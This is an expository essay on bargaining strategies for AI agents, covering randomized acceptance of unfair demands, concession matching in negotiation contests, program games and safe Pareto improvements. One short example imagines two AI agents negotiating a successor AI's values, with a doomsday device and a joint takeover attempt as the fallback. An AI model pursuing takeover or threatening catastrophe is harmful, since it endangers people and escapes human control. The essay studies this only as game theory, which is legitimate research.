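Random acceptance is at least as good for the agent as outright refusal in both columns. Compared with accepting everything up to 8, it gives the agent 0.67 less with each sincere demander and 3 more with each strategic one. The accommodating policy is therefore better only if more than nine in eleven demanders (about 82%) are sincere.

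The losses are larger when the agent also thinks it deserves more than half. If it considers 6 its fair share, it considers 4 fair for the demander, so it accepts a demand of 6 only two thirds of the time. The demander then expects 4 and the agent 2.67, which means they lose a third of the pie on average even though both are fair-minded.

Other acceptance rules also discourage unfair demands but waste more by rejecting more offers. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024), which extends the idea to threats, a reader proposed accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered. The demander still does best by asking for half. But the agent accepts an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under the earlier rule, and an offer of 1 only 10% of the time, compared with 55%.

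The demander also has to believe that the agent will sometimes refuse. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt at this by the head of a risk team at a financial technology company, who told a manager how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. The chance was 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for a formal improvement plan. The rating came back average, a ten-sided die showed 6, and the employee stayed. The employee had offered a way to make the roll checkable, but the manager thought it unnecessary and never saw the roll. An employee who had decided to stay regardless could have made the same announcement. A negotiating agent could bluff in the same way unless its counterpart can check how it draws its random numbers.

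### Why a second offer causes trouble

The calculations above assume that a refusal ends the negotiation. If the demander can try again and the agent judges each offer separately, the rule fails. Suppose the demander asks for 9, then 8, 7, 6 and 5, stopping when the agent accepts. Each unfair demand is worth just under 5 on its own, but the demander can make several, so it expects about 8.3 in total and leaves the agent about 1.7.

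Refusing all later unfair offers doesn't fix this, because the demander can ask for 9 and, if refused, offer an even split, for an expected payoff of 5 + 4/9 × 5 ≈ 7.2. To prevent this, the agent would have to refuse the even split as well. One reply to Samin's post suggests that the agent instead turn down every early offer, make counteroffers, and randomize whether to accept only when it believes the other side has made its final offer.

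A reader objected that counterparts sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, such as learning that their alternative to a deal is worse than expected. Refusing to reopen talks would lose many useful deals, but the reader could not find a rule that allowed for such cases without also rewarding demanders that faked them. This is a serious limitation for AI negotiators, which usually exchange several offers. The descending list handles repeated offers better because no deal on it gives a demander more than its fair payoff.

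### Bargaining with sets of fair outcomes

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes Yudkowsky's proposal to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes where that player doesn't feel exploited. This set may include outcomes where the player exploits others. The players then choose a point in the overlap of their fair sets that is efficient compared with the other points there.

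The overlap could be empty if players could call anything they liked fair, so the procedure restricts the fair sets. Whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one reply that doesn't leave it feeling exploited. These replies must form a convex set, so that any mixture of two acceptable replies is also acceptable, and the set must vary with the others' actions in a suitably continuous way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap. The overlap is closed and bounded, so it contains an efficient point.

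The second example in *Cooperative Oracles* is a single prisoner's dilemma in which both players want slightly more than an equal deal. Player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the expected payoffs are

u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q

If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. For player 1, that means payoffs of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for itself and 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 for player 2. It accepts less than 1.1 only if player 2 loses 0.1 for each unit of the shortfall:

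u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁)

Substituting the payoffs gives a limit on how often player 1 will cooperate:

p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70

Player 2 has the same limit with p and q swapped. The overlap of the two fair sets is a kite, and its only efficient point is where both limits bind and p = q. Solving p = (23 + 40p)/70 gives p = 23/30, so each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77.

Most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself. Each player believes the other deserves 0.8 instead of 1, and would limit the other to 0.8 even without the penalty of 0.1. This accounts for 0.2 of each player's loss, and the penalty adds only about 0.03.

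The same formula can leave player 1 worse off than if both players always defected. If player 2 considers it fair never to cooperate, then q = 0 and player 1's limit is 23/70, so player 1 may cooperate up to about a third of the time and get nothing back. Its payoff could be as low as −0.33, compared with 0 under mutual defection. Player 2 would get 0.66, which is still less than the 0.8 that player 1 thinks player 2 deserves. Yudkowsky's second condition, about no-deal payoffs, would prevent player 1's loss if player 1 built it into its fair set.

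The procedure also doesn't always lead to a single outcome. In another example, player 2 always cooperates and thinks that's fair, while player 1 wants only to avoid getting less than player 2. Every point in the overlap is then efficient, so the players still have to choose one.

### Whether the penalty can be zero

Soon after Yudkowsky published the proposal, a reader suggested a version without penalties, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. If the first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is, the outcome is (11, 12). This is better for both than (10, 11), and it is the best they can do if neither side may get more than the other thinks it deserves. Another reader pointed out that an agent committed to refusing blackmail has no obvious reason to add a penalty, since an unfair claim already gains the claimant nothing.

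But an unfair claim doesn't lower the claimant's own payoff. In the bottom row of the table of penalties, the second agent gets 100 whatever it claims to be fair, while the first agent's payoff falls from 100 to 94 to 88. A rational second agent therefore has no reason to choose the claim that is best for the first. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Any penalty above zero deters them from making unfair claims. Deterring an agent that gains from the other side's losses takes a larger penalty. If it values each point the other side loses at 0.2 points of its own, a penalty of 0.1 won't deter it but a penalty of 0.5 will.

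When excessive demands carry no extra penalty, a party can also gain from making one but can't lose by it. A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers a party that demands 70% of a pie in the hope that the other side will ask for only 30%. If the other side does, the demander gets 70%. If the other side instead demands 51% and applies no extra penalty, the demander still gets 49%, the same as after a modest demand.

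Yudkowsky replied that the penalty has to outweigh what a demander gains from any exploitable agents in the population. With a pie of 10, suppose 30% of agents accept a demand of 8 outright and the rest accept it with probability just under 5/8. A demander that asks for 8 then expects about 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9, more than its fair 5. To remove the incentive, the other 70% would have to accept with a probability below about 46%. The more flexible agents there are, the more deals everyone else has to refuse to deter greed. Ellingsen's model has a similar problem, since agents that insist on half protect the flexible ones without gaining anything themselves.

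One commenter concluded that the ideal penalty shrinks towards zero as agents get better at reading one another's decision procedures. That seems right if everyone follows the rule. But when some agents accept unfair demands, better information lets demanders target them. This leaves those agents worse off, though it may remove the need for large penalties elsewhere.

### What the agent has to know

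An agent can't use penalised acceptance to work out what is fair. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks the reader to suppose that a "magical" solution supplies the fair point. One commenter proposed the Nash formula, but that would settle what is fair only between agents that both accept it.

The rule also doesn't require the fair point to be reasonable, so it prevents exploitation only relative to whatever point an agent starts with. A greedy agent could decide that it deserves 8 of the 10 and accept smaller shares only with probabilities that keep its counterpart's expected share just under 2. A counterpart that best-responds would then offer it 8. If two such agents meet and one demands 8, the other accepts about a quarter of the time, so on average they waste about three quarters of the pie.

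Once both sides have chosen their fair points, they don't need a common scale of payoffs. The agent compares what the demander would get with what the demander would have got under the fair deal, and changing the units of the demander's payoff changes both figures in the same way. But the agent must know roughly what a deal is worth to the demander. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. A reader answered that a driver should swerve when a boulder rolls towards the car, and that demanders would therefore try to look like boulders. Samin replied that an agent should get out of the way of a natural boulder but not of one that somebody sent to make it swerve. The agent then has to tell a sincere demander from a strategic one, a difficulty the rule avoids only when the agent knows the payoffs.

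Outside options can defeat the rule as well. Suppose a buyer wants 100 paperclips worth 2 each, which cost the seller nothing to make, and the fair price is 1. The buyer's fair gain is 100. If the buyer insists on a price of 0.8, the seller might agree to sell only 50, so that the buyer gains 60. But the buyer can then buy the other 50 from another seller on the same terms and gain 120 in total. Yudkowsky therefore says the agent must count everything the other side will end up with, including from other deals. Random acceptance has the same weakness. A demander that can move between agents with little effort will eventually find one that happens to accept, and this is easy when an AI agent runs as thousands of copies.

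With three or more parties, it's unclear whether an agent should object when one counterpart gains at another's expense. *Cooperative Oracles* covers any number of players, but the answer there depends on each player's fair set. One commenter saw an advantage in having more parties. If Alice and Bob disagree, each could get what the other considers fair, and Charlie could get whatever they would otherwise have wasted. The outcome would be efficient as long as neither could secretly arrange for Charlie to hand back the surplus. This fails if everyone who could take Charlie's role is already a party to the dispute.

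Should an agent change its fair point after many of its own offers fail? If agents never do, refusals could be almost as frequent in complicated negotiations as if nobody ever gave way. But an agent that changes its fair point under pressure gives others a reason to pressure it. Samin told a reader that some learning from refusals would be acceptable among people who are still working out how much effort a task takes each of them, but probably not between strangers with different values, and certainly not towards a lopsided split.

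### Demanders that commit before they look

The rule deters a demander that knows about it and cares about the result. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that this assumes too much, because the counterpart may already have committed to a high demand, believing that most agents will give in.

*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why a capable bargainer might make a firm demand without first checking what the other side will accept. Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them. Bob could read Alice's program first and then choose a compatible demand, but Alice may have written hers to demand more from anyone who reads it, because a reader probably intends to adapt. Her program can also demand more if Bob chooses without reading it but has his program back down after a clash. Depending on his beliefs and how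 bad a conflict would be for him, Bob may therefore prefer to choose a firm demand without reading her program.

Bob's choice can be reasonable when he makes it and still turn out badly. Suppose he believes that 70% of agents will accept a demand of 8 and the rest will refuse. He expects to get 5.6 if he demands 8, compared with 5 if he demands half, so he commits to 8. If Alice's agent follows the random rule, Bob averages just under 5 and she averages 1.25. He would have done slightly better by demanding half, but he couldn't have known that without looking at her agent's rule. If Alice has also committed to demanding 8, neither gets anything.

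Defenders of the rule answer that committing early gains Bob nothing against it. The agent responds to the demand itself, so a demand for 9 that Bob locked in yesterday has the same chance of success as a negotiable one he makes today. Samin reports that many people found it more intuitive after seeing this that smart agents probably won't race to commit first. Even if Bob commits to demanding 8, the agent still accepts more than 60% of the time, whereas an agent that never gave in would get nothing.

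Critics think this addresses only half of the problem. A commenter on Samin's post observed that the two sides face similar decisions. The target wants a policy of ignoring threats so that others will stop making them, and the demander wants a policy of ignoring resistance so that targets will give in. Some further factor, such as cooperation between potential targets, has to favour the target, and other factors could favour the demander. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised a practical version of the problem. If the other side replies that it locked in its offer before hearing the agent's probabilities, announcing them can no longer influence that offer, and the agent has to decide whether to randomize its response at all. If it then gives in for certain, the announcement was a bluff.

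DiGiovanni also objects that both sides might not agree to use the descending list. For example, an AI system called Clippy might expect its rival, Friendly, to back down in a conflict. If Clippy agrees to use the list, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging fight and may start with a higher demand, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder than proving what it is demanding now.

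The rule may still limit the damage when two commitments clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid commitment races by committing before it simulated the other side. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and claimed only that penalties of this kind can stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

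The comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* has an example of a small overlap, in which two sides each demand 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of 2% wastes 6% of the pie. Larger overlaps waste much more. By the same formula, two sides that each demand 60% keep only 20% each, and two that each demand two thirds keep nothing. A lighter penalty would save more of the pie but would do less to discourage high demands.

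How often agents commit blind probably depends on how often they bargain. In a market with many small deals, a company whose agents always demand 8 would see them fail more than a third of the time against agents that follow the random rule, and could compare its profits with those of companies that ask for half. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation, so it doesn't capture this kind of learning. It fits a single high-stakes dispute better, because the parties may never have faced anything similar. DiGiovanni doubts that they could predict each other well from smaller past disputes, and a demander that commits on a wrong guess may not get another chance to correct it.

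## Matching the other side's concessions step by step

An agent that accepts unfair terms with a calculated probability has to know roughly what each deal is worth to its counterpart. A matching agent can manage with less. It observes how far the counterpart has moved from its earlier demand and moves in proportion:

own next concession = r × counterpart's last concession

With r = 1, the agent matches its counterpart's concessions in full, and with r = 1/4 it concedes a quarter as much as its counterpart does. A matching agent only has to measure its counterpart's moves, whereas the norm-adaptive algorithm amTFT(W) has to recognise which norm its counterpart is following.

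Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points and each opens by demanding 90. They take turns, starting with party 1, and reach a deal once their demands add up to 100 or less. A party that always concedes lowers its demand by 10 every turn. Party 2's matching policy waits for party 1 to concede first. Party 1's matching policy may or may not begin with an unprompted concession of 10.

| | Party 2 always concedes | Party 2 never concedes | Party 2 waits, then matches |
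|---|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 always concedes** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 | 50, 50 |
| **Party 1 never concedes** | 90, 10 | no deal | no deal |
| **Party 1 matches after a free first step** | 50, 50 | no deal | 50, 50 |
| **Party 1 matches without a first step** | 50, 50 | no deal | no deal |

When both parties match and party 1 concedes first, their successive demands are 80, 80, 70, 70, 60, 60, 50, 50. A party that never concedes gets 90 from one that always does, but nothing from a matcher. A strategic demander that knows it faces a matcher therefore does better to concede. But a matcher also reaches no deal with a counterpart that sincerely refuses to concede, so matching helps only with counterparts that are willing to concede.

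### Who moves first

If two bargainers match concessions but each waits for the other to go first, neither will concede. In 1962, when the Cold War powers were answering each other's threats with more threats, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a solution called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes it, one side makes small conciliatory moves on its own initiative and announces them in advance. If the other side reciprocates, larger moves follow. John F. Kennedy and George H. W. Bush both took such steps with Moscow over nuclear weapons. But both sides had other reasons to negotiate, so it's hard to say how much the first steps contributed.

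Party 1 loses little by conceding first if its first step is small. Suppose party 2 accepts the 10-point concession without returning it and only then starts to match. Bargaining resumes with party 1 demanding 80 and party 2 demanding 90, and it ends at 45 and 55, so party 1 loses 5 points, half the size of its step. The loss grows if party 1 makes another unreturned concession whenever talks stall, because party 2 then gains by stalling. An agent that could read its counterpart's code might check beforehand that the counterpart will reciprocate, but a matching agent can judge only from past moves.

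### How people respond to partial matching

In principle, a party could get better terms by matching only part of each concession. If party 2 returns a quarter of what it receives, party 1 has to cover four fifths of the distance between the opening demands. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) tested whether people put up with this.

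In one experiment, 173 people in Germany, mostly students, negotiated by online chat to buy a factory. The buyer could build a new one for €30 million and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price in between suited both. Talks began from offers of €11 million and €31 million. The seller was really an experimenter following a script, who answered each concession over six rounds with one either equally large or a quarter of the size.

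| Seller's concessions | Negotiations that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| Full size in all six rounds | 14.0% |
| Full size for three rounds, then a quarter | 30.2% |
| A quarter for three rounds, then full size | 32.6% |
| A quarter in all six rounds | 68.2% |

The order of the seller's concessions barely affected the breakdown rate, although buyers rated the seller as more competitive when the small concessions came first. The total amount conceded mattered more. Buyers who got only small concessions grew angrier and came to doubt that the seller wanted a deal.

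Full matching also earned the seller more. If buyers never withdrew an offer, a seller that matched in full got at least €21 million per deal, which is €9 million above its alternative. It reached a deal in 86% of negotiations, so its average gain was at least €7.7 million per negotiation. A seller that returned only a quarter of each concession reached a deal in 32% of negotiations. If buyers paid no more than €30 million, it gained at most €18 million per deal, or an average of at most €5.7 million per negotiation.

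The participants received €15 whatever happened, so they lost no money by walking away. People with real money at stake might tolerate more. Earlier experiments with programmed opponents were smaller, with 16 to 24 people per condition. Mertes and colleagues report that breakdown became more likely when the opponent reduced its concessions (Hamner, 1974) or delayed them (Esser and Komorita, 1975), but that a third experiment (Maxwell and colleagues, 2003) showed no clear difference between full and reduced matching.

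### Matching rules in negotiating programs

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, designed agents to negotiate over business services, such as the design of a customer's network at British Telecom. Some of their tactics concede as a deadline approaches or a resource runs out, and others imitate the counterpart. If x is the agent's last offer, and the counterpart has just moved from y₁ to y₂, the two basic imitative tactics are:

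relative: next offer = x × y₁/y₂

absolute: next offer = x + (y₁ − y₂)

If a seller comes down from 40 to 36 and the buyer's last offer was 20, the buyer goes up to 22.2 under the relative rule and to 24 under the absolute rule. A third version averages the counterpart's percentage changes over several offers. The agent also has to stay within its own price limits. None of these tactics works until the counterpart has made at least two offers, so the agents began with a time-based tactic, which also kept two imitators from waiting for each other.

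Faratin and colleagues tested nine tactics for bargaining over a price in 200 simulated settings. When there was plenty of time, agents that conceded at a steady rate did best on average, and agents that imitated their opponent did almost as well. Agents that held out almost until the deadline got good terms but made far fewer deals. Imitators at best equalled the most successful tactic.

*A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) describes a matching agent that reached the 2011 final of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between programs. The programs negotiated over several issues at once without knowing each other's payoffs. The agent could use either its own payoffs or its estimate of the counterpart's to measure a concession and to decide how much to give back. It used its own for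 both because those were the only payoffs it knew for certain.

Simple mirroring was too generous. If the counterpart offered the agent half of the agent's maximum payoff, the agent would give up half in return and settle there, although many of the contest's problems had deals worth much more to both sides. Baarslag and colleagues therefore had the agent estimate the deal the Nash formula would choose and aim for it. If the counterpart has come 70% of the way to this deal, the agent also comes 70% of the way from its own side.

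The agent was tough with stubborn opponents and accommodating with those that conceded easily. It missed the top ranks because it didn't take enough advantage of the easy ones. Near the deadline, it would also accept an offer if it did not expect a better one, so a stubborn opponent that knew this could exploit it by waiting.

### How matching agents rank

MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers"), the most successful matcher in these contests, is also one of the simplest. It ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and proposes them in that order. It moves down to the next deal only if the counterpart has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. Otherwise it repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to propose. Because MiCRO moves whenever the counts are equal, two MiCRO agents don't get stuck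 waiting for each other.

De Jonge's *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) reports that MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four earlier contests, although it doesn't try to learn about its opponent. When MiCRO itself competed, it came ninth out of 19 in 2022 and second out of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025). A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that it would have been the best choice if everyone could pick their agent strategically. The difference is probably due to the contests' use of average scores, which reward agents that exploit weaker opponents. MiCRO's designer says in *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022) that it can't do this, but that it is very hard to exploit.

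Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues then tested a version for three parties against three former ANAC winners. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Average payoff | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is small enough to be due to chance. The results for particular groups are more informative. When the other two parties both used MiCRO, the third averaged 0.84 with MiCRO and only 0.61 with PonPoko, the toughest of the four, so toughness didn't help against two matchers. But one stubborn party can make matching a poor choice for the rest. When the other two parties used MiCRO and PonPoko, the third did worst with MiCRO (0.63) and best with AgreeableAgent (0.70).

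A matcher with several counterparts also has to choose whose concessions to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues rejected matching the counterpart that has conceded most, because two agents doing this would keep answering each other's concessions while a third party benefited without conceding. Their version matches the counterpart that has conceded least. It deadlocked at first because accepting another party's offer, instead of making a new one, didn't count as a concession. Counting it as one solved the problem.

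Newer contests are a poor guide to how matchers would rank today. The 2025 contest focused on sequences of deals and on supply chains where an agent negotiates with many others at once, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists scores without describing strategies.

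Rankings from isolated negotiations may not carry over to markets. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran nine types of negotiating program in a simulated freight market. One had been trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations. When it acted as a carrier, its rate of winning customers fell from 62% to 16% when customers were scarce and it had to compete with other carriers. A matcher that holds back until its customer concedes could similarly lose that customer to a rival.

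### Concessions that cost the other side nothing

A party can prepare for matching by opening with an inflated demand. If two parties dividing 100 points open at a and b and match each other in full, party 1 ends up with

(100 + a − b)/2

Each extra point a party adds to its opening demand is therefore worth half a point in the final deal. If party 1 opens at 60 and party 2 at 90, each concedes 25 and they settle at 35 and 65. The concessions are equal in size, but party 2 has mostly given up points that it had no serious claim to.

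Baarslag and colleagues' method removes this advantage by measuring each party's progress towards a target. With a target of 50 each, party 2 has to come down by 40 and party 1 by only 10, so when party 2 has gone 70% of the way, to 62, party 1 has moved the same share, to 53. But the agent needs a fair target, and a counterpart with a different idea of what is fair will see the agent as giving 7 points in return for 28. The agent also has to estimate the target from the counterpart's offers, which may be misleading. ANAC's league now rewards agents partly for how well they mislead their opponents.

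MiCRO counts offers and ignores their size, so an opponent gains no extra advantage by opening with an extreme offer. An opponent might still exploit it by making new offers that concede nothing. Suppose a seller cares only about the price of a car, while the buyer also cares about the colour. The seller can make ten new offers at its top price by changing the colour each time, and a buyer that uses MiCRO makes real concessions in reply. MiCRO's designers present it as a benchmark and do not recommend it for practical use.

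A counterpart can exploit an agent that looks only at the last move by withdrawing an offer and then making it again. In the factory experiment, a buyer could have gone from €11 million to €15 million, back to €11 million, and up to €15 million again. The seller's script would have rewarded both increases, giving up €8 million in return for a net increase of €4 million. An agent can prevent this by counting only improvements on the counterpart's best offer so far.

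### When each side thinks it gave more

Two honest parties can also disagree about whether their concessions were equal. Suppose the players in the concert game bargain over the probability that a shared random draw picks Bach. Player 1 opens at 100% and player 2 at 0%. A move of 10 percentage points by either side changes player 1's payoff by 0.2 and player 2's by 0.1.

If each player moves by 10 points, player 1 can object that it gave up 0.2 while player 2 gave up only 0.1. Player 2 can object that its move gave player 1 0.2, while player 1's move gave it only 0.1. Both are right, because they agree on every number and disagree only about whether to measure a concession by what the giver loses or by what the receiver gains. The table, an original calculation, shows the outcome of full matching under each measure.

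| What both players match | Final probability of Bach | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the player who concedes | 2/3 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| Percentage points | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Benefit to the other player | 1/3 | 2.67, 1.67 |

The measure of concessions thus determines the agreement, just as a fairness norm does. Matching percentage points leads to the fair coin, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas also give. The other two measures require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's.

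If player 1 matches costs and player 2 matches benefits, each answers a move with one half as large. A first step of 10 points leads to replies of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Together these approach 20 points, and the players started 100 apart. In general, if both sides return a fraction r of each move, a first step of c closes a total gap of

c + rc + r²c + ... = c/(1 − r)

Smaller disagreements can also stop a deal. If each side returns only five sixths of what it receives, all the concessions together add up to six times the first. Two parties that start 80 points apart would then stall after a first concession of 10, which leads to a total of only 60, but could reach a deal after one of 14, which leads to 84. A small first concession limits what the other side can take without giving anything back, but it may be too small to lead to a deal.

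The choice of measure can favour one side even when the parties negotiate over a single price. In Faratin and colleagues' simulations, buyers did better than sellers. The researchers suspected that the relative tactics caused this, because 10% of a seller's high price is more money than 10% of a buyer's low offer. The gap narrowed when they removed the imitative agents. If a buyer offering 20 and a seller asking 40 both follow the relative rule, they meet at about 28.3, below the midpoint of 30.

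Player 1's agent could avoid a stalemate by accepting whichever measure its counterpart uses. It would then be norm-adaptive about measures, so a strategic player 2 would insist on matching benefits. Player 1 would get 2.67 instead of the 3.33 it gets when both match costs. That loss of 0.67 is a third of what player 1 loses when it gives way on the concert itself and gets 2 instead of 4.

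## Conceding only to counterparts that are committed to concede

A matching agent has to make a concession before it learns whether its counterpart will return it. Software agents could avoid the risk of an unreturned concession if they could read each other's code before bargaining. Player 1's agent could then make a concession that takes effect only if player 2's agent contains a corresponding commitment.

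### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move in the original game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

Program games can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In 1984, R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, but a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

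Reading code doesn't settle which of several good deals to choose. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can turn any equilibrium without randomization into a program equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore each other's code. In the concert game, two programs that always choose Bach are therefore in equilibrium, and so are two that always choose Stravinsky.

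DiGiovanni and colleagues use a Scheduling Game to show how such programs can clash. Two AI assistants each choose a time slot for a meeting between their principals, who meet only if the slots match.

| | Player 2 chooses slot 1 | Player 2 chooses slot 2 | Player 2 chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
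| **Player 1 chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit the program "choose slot 1 if the other program always chooses slot 1, and otherwise choose slot 2". Player 1's best reply is a program that always chooses slot 1. If player 2 has the corresponding belief about player 1, it submits a program that always chooses slot 2, and the principals never meet. Each player chose the best program given its belief, but both beliefs were wrong. This is called a subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues want to make this kind of failure less harmful.

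### Improvements that work whatever the original strategies were

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original strategies were, and makes someone better off in at least some cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), which is about people who delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it.

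For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would have. They would have to agree on how likely each would have been to win, even if they disagree about who deserves the territory.

DiGiovanni gives a more extreme example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause to its program under which both will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices if the other program has the same clause and their demands clash. Neither agent lowers its demand, and they still fight, but the result is better for both than the doomsday device.

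DiGiovanni and colleagues call a program with such a clause a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part of the improvement. Otherwise it does what its default program would have done.

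In the Scheduling Game, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults choose different slots. The two insistent assistants would then get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

Adding the clause never hurts a player if other players don't treat its program worse for including the clause. The program acts as before if renegotiation fails, and the outcome is at least as good if it succeeds. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players weakly prefer to add the clause, and assume that they add it when they are indifferent.

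But the clause works only if both programs propose the same improvement. If player 1's program proposes slot 1 and player 2's proposes slot 3, both return to their defaults and the principals don't meet. So the players have to bargain over the improvement just as they did over the meeting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

### Offering several outcomes at once

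To make agreement more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. They call the method conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each program goes through these steps:

1. Check whether the other program has this same structure. If not, run the default program and stop.
2. Work out â, the outcome the two default programs would produce against each other.
3. Find the agreement set, I = RN₁(RN₂, â) ∩ RN₂(RN₁, â). Here RN₁ and RN₂ are the players' rules for choosing which outcomes to accept, and each rule may accept only outcomes at least as good for both players as â. The set I contains everything that both rules accept.
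4. If I is not empty, replace â with sel(I). This is the outcome chosen by a selection rule that both programs share, and it must be efficient compared with the others in I.
5. Play this player's part of â, which is still the default outcome if I was empty.

Suppose player 1 accepts slot 1, worth (3, 1), and anything no better than slot 1 for either player. Player 2 accepts slot 2, worth (1, 3), and anything no better than slot 2 for either player. Their sets overlap in outcomes worth at most 1 to each, so the selection rule picks slot 3. If player 2 had also accepted slot 1, the rule would have picked slot 1, because it is better for player 1 than slot 3 and no worse for player 2. Player 1's offer therefore protects it against an insistent counterpart, and player 1 still gets its favourite slot when the counterpart is more flexible.

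The formula in step 3 lets each player's rule depend on the other's. Example 4.2 in the paper shows why this matters. Below is a version with numbers added for illustration. Player 1 originally accepts two lotteries:

- slot 1 with probability 80% and no meeting otherwise, worth (2.4, 0.8)
- slot 3 with probability 50% and no meeting otherwise, worth (0.5, 0.5)

A tough player 2 accepts the second lottery or a guaranteed meeting in slot 3. A more accommodating player 2 also accepts the first lottery. The table shows what happens when player 1 considers adding the guaranteed slot 3 meeting to its set.

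| Player 1's offer | Against a tough player 2 | Against an accommodating player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two lotteries only | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| Slot 3 added against everyone | 1, 1 | possibly 1, 1 |
| Slot 3 added only against the tough player 2 | 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.8 |

Offering slot 3 to everyone helps player 1 against the tough counterpart but may lower its payoff from 2.4 to 1 against the accommodating one. The agreement set then contains both (2.4, 0.8) and (1, 1), and neither is better for both players, so the selection rule can choose either. Player 1 avoids this risk by conceding only to counterparts that would otherwise leave it with less.

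### What each party can secure

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, so here it is (1, 1), which is also what the players get in slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use this point to decide which concessions are safe to add. Suppose two programs would end up at an outcome a. Player 1 extends its offer by adding every feasible outcome in which

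- player 1 gets at least the larger of its payoff at a and its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum, and
- player 2 gets exactly the larger of its own two payoffs at those points.

Against the accommodating player 2 above, player 1 would add outcomes from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1). These would raise player 2's payoff from 0.8 to 1 without lowering player 1's.

The paper's main result, Theorem 3, concerns any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than it would at the Pareto meet minimum. Under the theorem's assumptions, every player weakly prefers to extend its program in this way. If all of them do, they are still in a subjective equilibrium, and each gets at least its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. The argument for two players runs as follows:

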